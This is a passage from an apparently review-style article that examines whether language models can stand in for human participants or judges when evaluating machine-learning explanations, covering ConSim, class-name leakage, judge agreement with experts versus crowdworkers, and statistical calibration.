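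ConSim describes this as "high correlations with human performance", which overstates the evidence. It covers only nine conclusions from one experiment, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the original study in training.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) later tested the limits of ConSim's method. It shares ConSim's first author, but most of the team is new. The study first reproduced the broad ranking with a different simulator. It then extended the test to highlighted words and written explanations, using six datasets and four simulators: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B.

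When the simulators could see the class names, explanations made little difference. Concepts generally raised agreement with the classifier by one to three percentage points for three of the simulators, and Llama did worse with most explanations than with none. On several datasets, simulators given only the task description and the class names agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time.

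Suppose the classifier labels 10 of 20 test items correctly. A simulator that always gives the true label will agree with the classifier on those 10, a score of 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 agrees on 14, so it must match at least four of the classifier's ten mistakes. These simulators knew nothing about the classifier, so they must have made the same mistakes independently. Presumably some texts mislead almost any reader. For example, a surgeon's biography that mentions patients and a hospital but no operations looks like a physician's. A score of 0.7 is therefore evidence that an explanation helped only if the score without the explanation was lower.

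The simulators most clearly solved the task themselves on film reviews from IMDB. Given only the class names, every simulator gave the true label more than 90% of the time. Their agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53%, whatever else the researchers added to the prompt.

Good and bad explanations could also get the same score. In a test on classifying people as dentists, physicians or surgeons, the main concept that SVD found for "dentist" was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", marked as evidence against the class, while the main concept from the sparse autoencoder was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", marked as evidence for it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. A simulator that already knows what dentists do can recognise a dentist with either explanation.

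Poché and colleagues also told a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when the simulator would disagree with it, but this generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most clearly with emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on their own knowledge. The researchers caution that these results do not prove that simulators never use explanations. The explanations may also have contained little useful information.

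### Explanations that give away the class

Hiding the class names was meant to stop simulators from solving the task directly. To check whether it did, Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that only names the class. When the class names were visible, this explanation linked "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon", which adds nothing, and its average score was within 0.002 of the score for no explanation. When the names were hidden, it linked Class_0 to "surgeon" and scored higher than every real method, 0.022 above the second-place sparse autoencoder and 0.138 above no explanation.

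A simulator that knows Class_0 means "surgeon" can go back to solving the task itself. The explanation doesn't show how the classifier decides, and would never reveal an association between Indian names and dentists. A high score with hidden class names may therefore only mean that the explanation helped the simulator work out what the classes were.

Real explanations can raise scores in the same way, since "neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons" also identifies Class_0. In ConSim, explanations clearly beat no explanation only when the class names were hidden, so its ranking of methods may partly reflect how plainly each method's words name the class. Removing the class names from the explanations as well would not fully solve this, because synonyms would still reveal them.

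People could use the same trick, but it probably would not have helped them much with the mushrooms in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, because most people cannot tell whether a mushroom is poisonous, even if they know that "Type 1" means poisonous.

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who use LLM simulators should:

- include more of the classifier's mistakes, which depend more on how that particular classifier works
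- include an explanation that only names the class, to check whether the ranking rewards giving the class away
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each
- repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size and statistical significance of the differences
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot solve from general knowledge

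Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. But larger models are better at solving the task themselves, and in ConSim, GPT-4o-mini also showed no clear benefit from explanations when it could see the class names.

### Language models as judges of explanation quality

Researchers can also have a language model rate an explanation. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and a small Mistral model with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. The people and models received the measurements of six iris flowers and the average measurements of two species. Each flower came with LIME weights, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They predicted each flower's species and rated the explanation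 from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. The researchers collected 38 sets of answers from each model to match the number of people.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the judges' average scores differed, but did not report a correlation or any other direct measure of agreement. The table gives the number of ratings on which each model differed significantly from people.

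| | GPT-4o | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Similar flowers | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| No explanation | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both models' accuracy in predicting the species also differed significantly from people's, whatever the explanation. Accuracy differed with and without explanations for both people and Mistral, but did not change significantly for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have answered from the species averages, much as ConSim's simulators answered from general knowledge.

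Even the zeros in the table are weak evidence of agreement, because two groups can have similar averages while disagreeing about individual flowers. Also, 38 answers from a model are not equivalent to answers from 38 people. GPT-4o's were almost identical to each other, judging by the F statistic, which compares the differences between explanations with the spread of answers about each one. For understandability, it was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human judges but not yet replace them.

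*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reported correlations between ratings by three language models and the results of a user study of explanations that models gave for their own answers. The highest correlations were about 0.5, and none was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.5 would normally be significant with more than about 15 data points, so the comparison must have been very small, and the models may still agree moderately with people. Two of the models agreed closely with each other about trustworthiness (0.86), while the third agreed with neither. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people, and this includes the agreement among the three simulators that ranked NMF first in ConSim.

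How well a language model agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Diya Narayanan, 2026) compares a model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the model did. If this is also true of explanations, a model that agrees with experts could still be a poor substitute for lay participants.

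### Screening methods or replacing people

Madsen and colleagues object to simulated users because making an explanation informative to people is hard and often takes knowledge from social science and human-computer interaction. A program may succeed with an explanation that people would find confusing. The SimEvals results are consistent with this concern, since the agents were more accurate than people in every row of the table.

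*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of human participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Testing an explanation on language models could therefore easily make it look useful when it does not help people.

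Most defenders of simulated participants want to use them to screen explanations before a human study. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest this for studies with doctors, whose time is scarce. ConSim also presents its scores as an approximation that might justify investing in studies with people. Sun goes further and uses a trained model's simulation score to approximate how useful an explanation is to people, citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between the two.

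Over-optimism does less damage in screening, because only the order of the methods matters. But the explanation that merely names the class shows that the order can be wrong too. The human study will probably expose a bad method that passes screening, but a good method that fails may never be tested on people.

The evidence needed depends on how the simulator is used. For screening, it would be enough to show, in earlier studies with similar tasks and explanations, that large differences between methods usually go in the same direction for the simulator and for people. Researchers should also test a few rejected methods on people to find out how often screening discards a useful one. SimEvals provides some evidence of agreement between the simulator and people, from three tasks, but ConSim provides none for its own ranking.

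Replacing participants requires much closer agreement. The simulator would have to predict the answers of the people it replaces, including their mistakes, about as well as another person from the same group could, and show no effect where people show none. Two statistical tests set a similar standard for replacing human annotators, the people who label data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn and accepts the model if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does significantly better than at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) requires that agreement among the annotators be no worse with the model than with people alone. None of the simulators described here has met such a standard, and in Hong and Roth's experiment the model judges matched people's predictions only 60% of the time.

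Hullman and colleagues describe a third option, statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. Suppose a simulator averages 80% on 2,000 items. On 100 of these, chosen at random, it averages 79% and people average 67%. In the simplest form of calibration, the researcher subtracts the 12-point difference from 80% and estimates that people would score 68% on the full set. The human sample corrects the simulator's average error, so the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. But if it predicts people's answers poorly, the combined estimate will be hardly more precise than one from the 100 human answers alone.

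### Whether a test without people is human-grounded

A simulation test that replaces people with an LLM is functionally-grounded, even when it uses the same questions as a human test, because the LLM's score is a proxy for people's performance. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend validating such proxies in experiments with people, but nobody has yet done this for ConSim's ranking. A calibrated study can still count as human-grounded because its estimate depends on real participants' answers.
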